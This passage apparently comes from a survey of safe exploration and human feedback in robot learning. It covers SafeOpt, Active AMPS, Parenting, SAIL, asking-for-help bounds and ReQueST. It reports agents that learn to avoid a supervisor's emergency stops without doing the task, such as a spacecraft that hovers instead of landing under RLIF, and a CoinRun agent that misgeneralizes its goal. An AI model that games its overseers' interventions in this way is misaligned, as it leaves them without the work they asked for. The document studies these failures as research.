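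Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes as close as the designer wants to the best setting it can safely reach. That may not be the best setting overall. If the settings lie along a line, a single unsafe setting between two safe regions keeps SafeOpt from crossing from one to the other. The result is below the threshold at the unsafe setting, so no accepted setting on the near side can have a large enough margin to show that a setting on the far side is safe. Sui and colleagues conclude that no safe algorithm with the same information can be expected to find the best setting overall, and they judge SafeOpt against the best setting it can safely reach.

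An approved route is a similar region, but it can expand even less. SafeOpt expands its safe set on its own, because a good result at one setting is evidence about neighbouring settings. An AMPS robot working alone on the nine-push route adds no approved pushes, however many cups it pushes.

Robots do encounter separate safe regions. *GoSafe*, a 2021 method for reaching them, divides the robot's possible states and settings into a grid, which is practical only if a few numbers describe the state. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to more complex machines. Its algorithm first explores as SafeOpt does. During each safe run, it records the states the robot passes through and the controller setting in use. Because what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller, that setting should be able to take over safely if the robot returns to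 one of those states.

With these backups stored, GoSafeOpt tries settings that it cannot yet show to be safe. During each run, it compares the robot's current state with the recorded ones. If none is close enough to guarantee that a backup could still keep the robot safe a moment later, the algorithm immediately switches to the best backup. If the run ends without a switch, the new setting was safe, and the algorithm explores nearby settings. It also records the settings that triggered a backup and may retry them after learning more backups.

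Sukhija and colleagues compared SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target, using 20 runs of 200 trials each. SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller, because it had begun with nearly the best setting in its safe region. GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region, and its score on the task came within 0.007 of the best score found by exhaustive search. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. In a harder simulated task, a third method that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them performed about as well as GoSafeOpt, but it averaged more than fifteen unsafe trials, while GoSafeOpt made none.

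The researchers then had a real arm follow a path beside a wall. GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt in three runs of 50 trials, and the arm never hit the wall with either method. GoSafeOpt chose the highest stiffness available in two of the three directions, above the manufacturer's setting. The researchers could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so the improvement may have come from searching more widely within one region.

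The guarantee depends on knowing in advance how quickly results can change and how far the robot can move between measurements. Sukhija and colleagues say these assumptions are hard to verify in practice, and used a simulator to choose suitable values. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* raises the same concern about most methods of this type and proposes estimating one of the smoothness limits from data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) says these methods have worked on real systems but can tune only a few settings at a time.

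GoSafeOpt escapes a poor region by trying unproven policies while keeping a reliable way to stop. When a robot arm is near a wall, a computer can check its state a hundred times a second and pull it back. But no backup could save a cup that has started to fall, so the robot would have to check before pushing it.

### Behaviour that nobody objects to

A permitted set may also contain both good and poor policies. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) analyse a robot that does not know the task's reward. Its supervisor can intervene only by pressing an emergency stop, and the robot learns to behave so that the supervisor does not press it.

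They describe each policy by how often the robot takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

If random choices between actions count as policies too, all the possible patterns of behaviour together form a polytope, a solid with flat faces that usually has many dimensions. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor presses the stop after a given action, the rate of interventions is

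$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

This is a linear function, so the policies with the fewest interventions make up one face of the solid, which may be as small as a single corner. The face contains only the best behaviour if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one. If the supervisor stops just one dangerous action in one state, the face is large, and most of the policies on it may be useless. The researchers use the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies on the face to measure how informative the interventions are.

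In one simulation, a spacecraft had to land, and a programmed supervisor stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, a 2024 method that learns only to avoid interventions, taught the craft to stay away from the ground, so it avoided interventions but did not land. In a simulated running task, a robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, starts from an imperfect policy learned from demonstrations and penalises departures from it, which favours landing over hovering. When the supervisor reacted immediately, the spacecraft succeeded in 99% of attempts under RIFT and 62% under RLIF. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, RIFT still reached 99%, while RLIF fell to 1%.

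The improvement depends on what information the starting policy adds to the interventions. One starting policy that had learned only from the interventions succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT hardly changed that result because the policy contained no further information about the task. The researchers also proved that no rule for picking one policy from the face is best for every task, because for any policy the rule picks, some reward exists under which another policy on the same face would be better. All these experiments used simulated supervisors, so they do not show how informative a real person's interventions would be.

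An AMPS robot has two advantages over the hovering spacecraft. It takes an action unsupervised only after someone has praised that action, and it has a task reward for choosing among approved actions. If someone approves both a short route and a long one, its Q-values can favour the short one. But if only one push is approved in each square, the robot has only one policy it can follow unsupervised, and the reward cannot change what it does.

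This suggests that a teacher who wants the robot to keep improving should approve every harmless push, not only the best one. On the 48-square table, 164 of the 192 pushes keep the cup on the table. If somebody approved all 164, the restriction would block only the pushes that send the cup over the edge, and the robot could search for the shortest route alone without dropping a cup. However, the robot would be less predictable, and the teacher would have to press "Good" at least 164 times, nearly twice as many judgements as the most active participant gave in 2018. The participants also tended to press "Bad" for any push away from the goal, which would have left the robot with far fewer approved pushes.

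### The price of waiting and the price of exploring

Whether to let the robot explore alone depends on how the likely gain compares with the likely damage. Assume that 20 episodes of exploring alone would lead it to the five-push route, which earns 4 points more per episode than the nine-push one. In each of those 20 episodes, it has a 10% chance of dropping a cup, which loses 125 points. The expected loss is 20 × 0.1 × 125 = 250 points. The better route would make up for this loss after 250 / 4 = 62.5 episodes, which rounds up to 63.

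The answer changes greatly with the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Chance of a loss in each episode | Size of the loss | Later gain per episode | Episodes needed to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 4 | 63 |
| 1% | 125 | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 125 | 2 | 125 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 4 | 625 |

A robot that moves several cups a day would make up the first of these losses within weeks, so a restriction that lasted for years would reduce its total reward. But this assumes that exploring always finds the better route. If it succeeded only half the time, the expected gain would fall to 2 points, and the robot would take twice as long to make up the loss.

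The restriction also looks better if the robot can explore while supervised. If a supervisor attends one episode in five, the robot waits an average of 20 episodes to try a particular unseen push, and it loses 80 points in missed gains if that push is all it needs to switch routes. A robot exploring alone misses the same 80 points during its 20 episodes and loses an expected 250 more in falls. Waiting loses more points only if it takes more than about 83 episodes, which would happen if supervisors attended fewer than about one episode in twenty. This comparison favours waiting because it assumes that supervisors prevent every accident and that one successful try is enough. Frye and Feige added a later optimisation step to their method so that a program could improve on what its parent had approved.

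This calculation doesn't hold when the harm is irreversible, because there are no later episodes to make up for it. If a fall destroyed the robot as well as the cup, the robot would have about a 12% chance of surviving 20 episodes at 10% risk each. Its expected reward per episode afterwards would be 0.12 × 96, or about 12 points, while the restricted robot would go on earning 92. The exploring robot would need a risk below about 0.2% per episode to earn more in the long run. If the possible harm is an injury to a child, 4 extra points per cup would not justify even a risk that small.

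## Asking for attention when no approved action is known

The approved-action restriction gives no protection in a state with no approved action, because the robot then explores alone. A robot that can call for help could ask for a person's attention instead. In 2019, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added such requests to AMPS and named the result Active AMPS. They describe a person who watches a robot put away four cups in a row, then turns to the sink to wash up and doesn't see its first attempt at a plate. If the robot had called out before trying the plate, the person could have watched the action that most needed feedback.

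### When the robot asks

Before each action, the robot asks for attention if no action in its current state has a feedback balance of at least $\delta$ and at least $t$ actions have passed since its last request. The researchers set $\delta$ at 1. After asking, the robot explores as an attended AMPS robot would. If it does not ask, it behaves like an unattended one.

The printed pseudocode reverses the first check, so the robot asks for attention only where it already has an approved action. The paper's text gives the rule described here, and the results agree with it. In one long training run, the requests became rarer and stopped after 73 actions.

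The waiting time spares the teacher constant interruptions, but it leaves some gaps unsupervised. Suppose a share $p$ of the states the robot visits have no approved action, and these gaps fall at random. After each request come $t$ actions during which the robot can't ask, and they include $pt$ gaps on average. The share of gaps where it does ask is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+pt}$$

With gaps in 10% of states and $t = 2$, the robot asks for attention in 83% of the gaps it meets. But few people would tolerate being called as often as every third push. If the robot makes a push every ten seconds and may ask only once in half an hour, $t$ is 180 and the share drops to about 5%. In the other 95%, the robot uses its fallback with nobody watching. The share rises as the teacher fills the gaps, so it is lowest at the beginning.

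### Fewer requests in simulation

The researchers compared Active AMPS, with $t$ set at 2, with a version of AMPS that received attention on every third action of the cup-sorting task. Over 100 episodes, Active AMPS scored an average area of 8,880.6, against 7,999.7 for the fixed-interval version. A robot that sorted perfectly from the start would score about 9,500. Active AMPS received attention on 18.7 actions, compared with 184.7 for the fixed-interval version.

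The task suits a robot that asks for attention only when it knows no approved action. If cups of the same colour are interchangeable, there are 36 ways to arrange them, and the oracle approves of at least one action in each. It approves of removing a misplaced cup, placing a cup correctly, or declaring the job done when it is done. A few dozen approvals, one for each arrangement, could therefore be enough for the robot to stop asking.

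Kessler Faulkner and colleagues attribute the higher score to asking in more informative states. Some of it may also come from exploring less. The robot with fixed intervals tried unseen actions whenever attention was due, even in states where it already had a good action.

### Twelve people with other work to do

In a test with a real robot, the researchers gave 12 people a second job, copying lists of eight-letter words by hand at a desk facing away from the robot. Each person did three rounds of about 15 minutes, one with each algorithm, in varying order. Participants decided when to watch the robot under ordinary AMPS, while under the other two algorithms the robot called them over and told them when they could leave.

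The robot started each round with the same knowledge, including six approved actions from earlier training, and took 12 actions. The table gives the averages. The last row is the reward the robot earned in ten further simulated episodes, without feedback, using what it had learned in the round.

| | AMPS | Fixed intervals | Active AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that received feedback | 5.83 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
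| Words copied | 76.75 | 120.17 | 136.25 |
| Annoyance, from 1 (low) to 4 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Later reward | 761.4 | 761.0 | 761.8 |

The differences in feedback and words copied are statistically significant, but those in annoyance and later reward are not. Participants copied about 60 more words with Active AMPS than with AMPS, and fixed intervals produced nearly three quarters of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling people when to watch, with a smaller improvement from choosing the states.

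The study provides little evidence about learning, because 12 actions allow only about two complete sortings. The six approved actions also covered all but one of the states on a route from empty boxes to sorted cups, so the robot had little left to learn on that route.

Active AMPS depends on somebody answering the robot's request for attention. In the study, the robot stood still after each request until its camera found the participant's red jacket, but the published algorithm does not include this wait. A robot that followed the algorithm as published in an empty house would call out, get no reply and start exploring anyway.

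### Filling gaps without improving the route

The robot stops asking for attention in a state once any action there has a net approval. The robot on the nine-push route described earlier would never ask, because each square on its route has an approved push. Asking can fill gaps in a route, but it doesn't replace a poor approved action with a better one.

Active AMPS may keep the robot on a poor route even longer than AMPS does because, as written, it lets the robot try unseen actions only after making a request. If a teacher happened to watch the nine-push route, the robot would make only the approved pushes, whereas an ordinary AMPS robot would use some of that time to try others. The teacher could restart the requests by pressing "Bad" until no push in the square had a positive balance, but would first have to notice that the route was poor.

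Raising $\delta$ to 2 would help a little. The robot would keep asking until one action had two more "Goods" than "Bads", and the teacher would probably see some alternatives before then. The robot would still stop asking once any action reached the threshold, even if that action was not the best.

### Learning from answers and comparisons

Frye and Feige's *Parenting* method has a way to go beyond the first acceptable action. Their program pauses in unfamiliar surroundings and proposes two actions to its "parent", as described earlier. It then trains its policy to predict the answers. If the parent prefers action $a$ to action $b$ in state $s$, the training penalty is

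$$-\log \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)+\pi(b\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$. If the policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.6, the penalty is 1.39. Once training has swapped the two probabilities, it is 0.29.

In familiar surroundings, the program sometimes records pairs of short clips of its own behaviour. Both clips start from the same state, but one begins with the program's preferred action and the other with an alternative. The parent later says which clip is better, and the program learns from that answer in the same way.

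The clips start with a single action and gradually get longer, which Frye and Feige call maturation. In a two-action clip, the policy now in training chooses the first action and the finished one-action policy chooses the second. The order matters because the parent may not see far ahead. In Frye and Feige's example, a chess teacher who can look only one move ahead might reject a move that leads to checkmate two moves later. If the clip ends with a move the teacher already understands, the teacher can see the benefit of the first move.

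With perfect answers and enough training at each length, maturation is equivalent to value iteration, a standard method for calculating the best policy. If $V_0(s)$ is the reward the parent could collect from state $s$ by following their own policy, each stage calculates

$$V_T(s) = \max_a \left[r + V_{T-1}(s')\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for action $a$ and $s'$ is the state that follows. The program starts from the parent's policy and improves on it by looking one step further at each stage.

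Frye and Feige tested this in a simulated garden where the program had to water plants that kept drying out. The parent's policy of walking clockwise around the edge watered about two plants in ten steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning watered more than five. The program was guided only by the parent's judgement, but it came close to that second result after training on clips of up to four actions.

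The same process could lead a robot to a route shorter than nine pushes. A parent comparing two pushes would prefer the one that left the cup closer to the goal, even if they had never thought of a shorter route. But the robot has to make the alternative push before anyone can compare it. In familiar surroundings, the program makes that push without asking first, on the assumption that earlier answers have made dangerous actions unlikely.

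Maturation also takes many answers. The garden experiment used 1,000 questions at each of four clip lengths, all answered by a program that calculated each clip's exact value. *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019), by Faculty, the company where Frye and Feige worked, says tests are still needed to show how the method scales to more complex surroundings and whether it uses human input efficiently enough to be practical.

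### Choosing what to show passers-by

A robot in a public building may not have a teacher. In *SAIL*, Short, Allevato and Thomaz (2019) put a robot arm in the atrium of a university building, where it practised picking up a block, putting it in a bowl and pouring it out again. It started with one human demonstration of each skill and looked for other ways to perform it.

The robot first tried random variations in a simulator. It scored each one by how much the movement changed, $d_a$, and how much the final positions of the objects changed, $d_e$, both scaled from 0 to 1:

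$$\psi = 0.3\,d_a + 0.7\,(1-d_e)$$

A variation with a movement change of 0.8 scores 0.87 if its outcome change is 0.1, but 0.31 if its outcome change is 0.9. The robot kept the best 10 of 40 variations and practised them on the real table, whether or not anyone was there. It recorded joint effort, sound, movement and other sensor readings, and compared them with readings from attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures.

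When somebody stopped to watch, the robot chose the step whose readings resembled success and failure about equally, and asked whether that step had gone well. In laboratory tests, the robot needed fewer labels to tell good variations from bad ones this way than when it showed the step it had tried least. Unlike Active AMPS, SAIL can ask about an alternative when the robot already has a method that works. However, the robot carries out untested variations unsupervised, with only the simulator to screen them.

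Over six sessions of up to an hour each, passers-by labelled 163 of the robot's 496 actions, about one every two minutes. In the first two sessions, the robot asked people who arrived in the middle of a task to wait, and most left after one or two steps. Short and colleagues then changed the program to use whatever time people gave it, but most people still stayed for only a few steps.

The researchers still had to step in ten times during the robot's unsupervised practice, seven of them to retrieve objects that it had pushed or poured out of reach or off the table. On another occasion, a person walked away without answering and the control program froze.

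### What asking can guarantee

Since 2024, researchers have worked out when a learner can avoid disaster by asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers a learner that faces $T$ situations in a row and can ask a mentor to show it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the learner's overall chance of success is the product of these probabilities. Small risks therefore add up, and a learner that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% risk each has almost no chance of avoiding such a mistake.

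The first result is that, without further assumptions, a learner that asks less and less often may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, but knowing which one gives no information about the next section. If there are many more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them.

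Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in ordinary, harmless conditions. And the mentor's advice must carry over between similar situations, a condition called local generalization:

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in state $s$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. If $L$ is 0.01 per centimetre, using the mentor's advice from a state 2 centimetres away raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points compared with asking again.

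An ordinary learning method proposes an action, and the algorithm finds the nearest state where the mentor recommended that action. If that state is too far away, the learner asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The learning method limits how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the distance rule limits the damage from each disagreement. As $T$ grows, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of situations where the learner asks approach zero.

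Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to a learner whose actions determine which states it reaches next, with no resets after mistakes. Its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most an amount on the order of

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

and the number of questions is at most on the order of

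$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \frac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)$$

In these formulas, $n$ is how many numbers describe a state, $d$ measures the policy class's complexity, $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states the learner visits, and $\sigma$ is larger when the states are less concentrated in a few places. Both totals grow more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall and the rate of asking approach zero.

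The share of steps on which the learner asks for help may approach zero very slowly. If we ignore everything in the bound except the power of $T$, the number of steps, a learner with two numbers per state, such as a cup's position, would ask on about 10% of its first million steps. With ten numbers per state, it would ask on about 53%. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when $n$, the count of numbers per state, is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

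The guarantee also compares the learner only with its mentor. If the mentor takes nine pushes to move a cup, the learner can meet the guarantee by taking nine too. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy that, with a finite number of states, the learner can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

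The guarantees that Plaut and colleagues prove depend on the learner measuring the distance between states perfectly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it can be to recognise when to ask for help. The researchers trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the program learned to run to the right. They then moved the coin and let the program ask a second, expert program for help whenever it was unsure.

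Asking improved the results, but the program mostly asked after running past the coin and reaching the wall at the far right. It rarely asked when it met the coin in an unexpected place. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when the program was uncertain about its next action, and about as well as the best of the methods that looked for unusual images. The researchers found signs that the program's internal representation did not include the coin.

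A robot with a table of approvals avoids part of this problem because it can look up whether its state has an approved action. But the table can't show a change that the state doesn't include, such as a child coming to stand nearby, so the robot would have no reason to ask for attention.

### While the robot waits

The theory assumes that the mentor answers immediately, but Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that one may not always be available. If each of the 18.7 requests in the sorting simulation took five minutes to answer, the robot would lose about an hour and a half over 100 episodes. If everyone in a home had gone out for the day, a robot there would lose the rest of the day the first time it knew no approved action.

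Waiting wastes less time if the robot has something else to do. A designer could let the cup-pushing robot bring in a new cup whenever it was waiting for an answer, though the table might gradually fill with stranded cups. The robot would also need to know that it was safe to leave the old cup where it stood.

The robot could also ask sooner. With Active AMPS, it asks only after reaching a state with no approved action, which may be a bad place to stop. A robot that can predict where its actions lead could check whether the next state has an approved action, and ask about the hot pan before picking it up. It could also check a whole route while its teacher is still at home, and list the states that have no approved action.

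Three of the 12 people who tried Active AMPS suggested ways to make it easier to teach while copying words, such as giving feedback remotely. Frye and Feige suggest showing people a video forecast of each proposed action, which could work over a phone. But a remote person can't physically intervene, for example to catch a falling cup. Remote approval should therefore permit only the proposed action, and the robot should still count as unattended.

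The robot could also hand control to a policy that people already trust. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, analyse a learner whose mentors may be people or trusted AI policies. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible. After long experience of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the learner's confidence returns.

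Unlike Active AMPS, this learner also hands control to the mentor at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The mentor stays in charge for a while each time, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the mentor would still be choosing about a fifth of the actions around the millionth step. These handovers let the learner discover good strategies that it would never have looked for, including in states where it was already confident.

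Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner eventually matches or outperforms each of its mentors almost all the time. They also prove a safety result for events that a short computer program could detect. If such an event has never happened, the learner will not cause it while acting on its own until a mentor has caused it. However, the ideal learner in the proofs weighs possible worlds in a way that no real computer can carry out exactly.

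For a household robot, the trusted policy could be as simple as lowering whatever it is holding and moving the arm away. The designer would need to check beforehand that this policy is safe in states where nobody has approved any action. The robot would also need a time limit on each request for attention, so that it starts the policy if nobody comes.

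## Carrying approvals over to unfamiliar states

A robot that asks for attention fills the gaps in its approvals one at a time, and a large task has too many gaps for that. Adding a second cup to the 48-square table raises the number of combinations to judge from 192 to 18,048, because two different cups can stand in 48 × 47 = 2,256 arrangements, with eight possible pushes in each. A third cup raises it to over 1.2 million. The 88 judgements that the most active participant gave in 2018 would cover about 0.5% of the two-cup combinations.

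Camera images make the problem worse, because a robot almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, point out that a robot in a task with camera images will probably have no feedback for many of the states it encounters. In those states, an unattended AMPS robot has to use its fallback.

People can generalise their approvals to new states, but the lookup table can't. Someone who approves of pushing a cup east from the middle of the table would probably approve of the same push from the next square. A robot infers an approval when it uses existing judgements to predict that a person would approve an action they have never judged in that state.

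An inferred approval can be wrong because the robot mispredicts the person's verdict or because that verdict would itself be wrong. Suppose predictions match the person's verdict 90% of the time, the verdict is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The inferred approval is then right about 82% of the time, including the 1% of cases where the two errors cancel out.

### Copying the praised action

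Sarraf and Short proposed two rules in 2024 for an unattended robot in a state it has not explored. Under Best Action, the robot finds the action that has received the most praise across all states and raises that action's probability by 50%. Similarity does the same but uses only feedback from states that resemble the current one. The robot compares states by their features, which the designer writes as a string of binary digits.

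They tested both rules on a simulated 7-by-7 grid, where the robot had to push a cup from one corner to the opposite one. It earned 10 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for failing to, and lost 1 for every other step. An oracle gave feedback during the first five episodes and around episodes 20 to 25. Over 15 runs of 50 episodes, the average area under the learning curve was 10.6 for Best Action, 8.0 for Similarity and 1.6 for AMPS. Both rules did significantly better than AMPS but did not differ significantly from each other.

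Sarraf and Short then ran each algorithm on a real robot arm, again with the oracle as teacher. They report where the cup was at the end of episodes 7, 22 and 47. Under AMPS, it was at the goal in just one of the three, episode 22, while the oracle was watching. Under the two new rules, it was there in episodes 22 and 47. This is encouraging, but three observations of each algorithm are very little evidence.

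The simulation results are also hard to interpret. The shortest route takes 12 pushes and earns −1 point, so 50 perfect episodes would total −50, but all three reported areas are positive. Sarraf and Short do not explain the scale. Their pseudocode multiplies the praised action's probability by 0.5, which would make the robot less likely to choose it, although the text describes an increase.

They also write that they did not implement the part of AMPS that limits an unattended robot to approved actions, and used their own two rules instead. It isn't clear whether the AMPS robot in the comparison had this restriction. If it did not, the experiment compared their rules with something close to ordinary policy shaping.

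Even with a sound comparison, the experiment would not show that inferred approvals are safe, because it measured reward and the described scoring has no separate penalty for pushing the cup off the grid. The layout also suits both rules unusually well. The start and goal are in opposite corners, so the same two directions lead towards the goal from almost every square. A robot that copied either direction without looking at the cup's position would be right in 42 of the 48 squares other than the goal (87.5%).

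### A push that is right until the edge

The 2018 cup task shows what can go wrong when the goal is somewhere else. If the table's columns are numbered 0 to 5 from west to east and its rows 0 to 7 from south to north, the cup starts in column 2, row 1, and the goal is in column 5, row 3, on the eastern edge. The oracle, which approves of any push towards the goal, would approve of pushing east from 40 squares, south from 24, north from 18 and west from none. If its feedback covers the table evenly, pushing east receives the most approval.

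Three approved pushes east take the cup from its starting square to column 5, row 1. This square is at the edge of the table and on one of the shortest routes to the goal. The correct push here is north. A fourth push east drops the cup and loses 125 points.

Suppose nobody has judged any push from this edge square, and the four pushes have equal Q-values. The table shows how often an unattended robot would push the cup off the edge under different rules, with each rule's probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

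| Rule in the unfamiliar square | Chance of pushing east |
|---|---|
| AMPS, using its fallback | 25% |
| Best Action, as the text describes it | 33% |
| Best Action, as the pseudocode has it | 14% |
| Choosing only among inferred approvals | 100% |

The last row matters most for restricting the robot to approved actions. Best Action only nudges the robot towards the praised push, so a wrong inference does limited damage. If a designer treated inferred approvals like real ones, a wrong inference would do as much harm as a mistaken "Good" and would be worse than no approval.

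Comparing an unfamiliar square with similar ones avoids this only if the robot uses the right features. If it compares squares by distance, it may copy the push east from the next square to the west, where that push is right. If the features record whether the cup is at the eastern edge, the robot can learn from other edge squares that pushing east is wrong. But it also needs to know which side of the goal the cup is on, because pushing north is right in rows 0 to 2 and wrong above row 3.

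A mathematical limit on how quickly results can change, like the one in SafeOpt, would not help much either. The immediate result of pushing east drops from −1 to −125 within one square. With a limit loose enough to allow that drop, no approval would carry over to a neighbouring square.

The approval fails to carry over because it was given for the direction "east". The person presumably liked where the cup ended up, closer to the goal and still on the table. A robot that could predict the result of each push could carry over that judgement instead, and it would reject a push that sends the cup to the floor.

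### Learning to predict the judgement

Wei and colleagues replaced the lookup table with a neural network. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, estimates the probability that each action is right in a given state, including states where nobody has given feedback. As in ordinary policy shaping, the learner multiplies these probabilities by those derived from its Q-values.

The network has to learn from feedback that may be mistaken. If $y$ is its estimate that an action is right, $C$ is the assumed accuracy of the feedback, and $h$ is 1 for "Good" and 0 for "Bad", the probability of the feedback is

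$$L(y \mid h) = y\,C^{h}(1-C)^{1-h} + (1-y)\,C^{1-h}(1-C)^{h}$$

Training minimises $-\log L$. With $C = 0.9$, if the network gives an action zero probability of being right, a "Good" for that action still has a probability of 0.1. The penalty is then about 2.3, which limits the effect of one mistaken judgement on the network. A standard method that treated all feedback as correct would give an infinite penalty.

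Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with two joints and averaged the results over 100 random choices of settings. When feedback was always correct, the method's area under the learning curve was 16% higher than the same learner's without feedback. With 75% correct feedback, the advantage was about 4% and not statistically significant, and with 60% it disappeared.

Deep Policy Shaping was designed to speed up learning, so the influence of feedback fades over time. It limits the network's estimates to a range around 0.5 whose half-width is $0.5\alpha^t$ at time $t$. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, an estimate of 0, meaning a definite "no", becomes about 0.32 after 100 time steps. A designer who wanted to use the network as a safeguard would have to remove this limit.

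The network also has no built-in way to detect danger. If all its feedback came from columns 0 to 4 of the cup table, it would probably predict that pushing east is right in column 5 as well. To correct this, someone has to judge a push over the edge, and these methods let them do so only after the robot has made it.

### Judging behaviour that has not happened

People can judge an action without seeing it performed. Participants in the 2018 survey by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues rated every push on the table, including those that would push a cup over the edge, and no cups fell.

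ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), learns mainly from such judgements. DeepMind's shorter account of the same work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), explains that the aim is to learn about unsafe states without visiting them.

The method has three stages. The program first learns to predict how actions change the world, using recordings of earlier behaviour. It then generates short simulated sequences, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the program converts their average prediction into a reward:

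$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\,R_c$$

In one task, $R_c$ was 1 for a good step, −10 for an unsafe one and 0 for a neutral one. A step with a 10% chance of being labelled good and a 10% chance of being labelled unsafe would therefore score 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The person repeats the labelling until they are satisfied with the predictions. The program acts for real only after that, choosing actions by simulating their results.

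ReQueST looks for four kinds of sequence to show the person:

- those on which the four networks disagree most;
- those with the highest predicted reward, to expose bad behaviour that the networks rate highly;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- those least like anything the person has already labelled.

One experiment produced almost the same mistake as the cup at the edge. A program had to reach a goal on a map while avoiding a trap. In training it started from the lower left corner, where it rarely came near the trap, but it then had to start from the upper right corner, with the trap in its way. The first examples showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, at the goal, so the networks extrapolated that positions even further in that direction would be better. ReQueST's second kind of question then showed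 the user positions in the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error.

After this training, the networks identified every unsafe position in the test data and the program never entered the trap. Programs that learned from labels on their real behaviour failed 75% of the time. However, Reddy and colleagues gave the program the rules of movement for this task instead of having it learn them, and a simulated user with the correct labels answered every question. When the program started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real behaviour.

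In a second task, a car-racing game, the program used recordings of random driving to learn how the car moved. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a real car driven at random would have accidents, and they suggest learning from safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead. They also argue that one set of recordings can serve many later tasks. Of the four kinds of question, the kind found by searching for low-reward sequences mattered most in this game, because ordinary driving produced few examples of leaving the road.

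### ReQueST with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with human teachers in a simulated 3D arena. The program received a first-person view and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the program could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. From their recordings, about 10 million frames, the program learned to predict what it would see after each action. Other contractors spent 10 hours watching 700 simulated clips. They drew a curve for each clip showing how good or bad every moment was, from −1 to 1. The researchers also programmed a bonus for eating an apple, because the curves rewarded only being close to an apple.

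The resulting program ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learner ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Across arenas of different sizes, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than the standard learner. Its falls during training were all mistakes by the contractors who were exploring. Removing the recordings with falls did not significantly change how safe the finished program was.

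The form of feedback made a large difference. When contractors only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the program barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed an apple being eaten, so there were few good moments to label.

A program that has never seen a fall can avoid the edge because people mark positions close to it as bad. Rahtz and colleagues note that this depends on having some warning. When a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, there is no warning state between a safe grip and a broken cup. They suggest letting the program learn from dropped plastic cups, though it would then have to generalise from plastic to porcelain. Another difficulty is that a robot that learned to stay away from edges could never reach the goal in the cup-pushing task.

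Rahtz and colleagues say it is hard to know how much data a real task such as loading a dishwasher would need. If it took 160 hours of careful exploration, few households would provide that, so a manufacturer would probably have to train the predictor in advance.

### Recent models of safety

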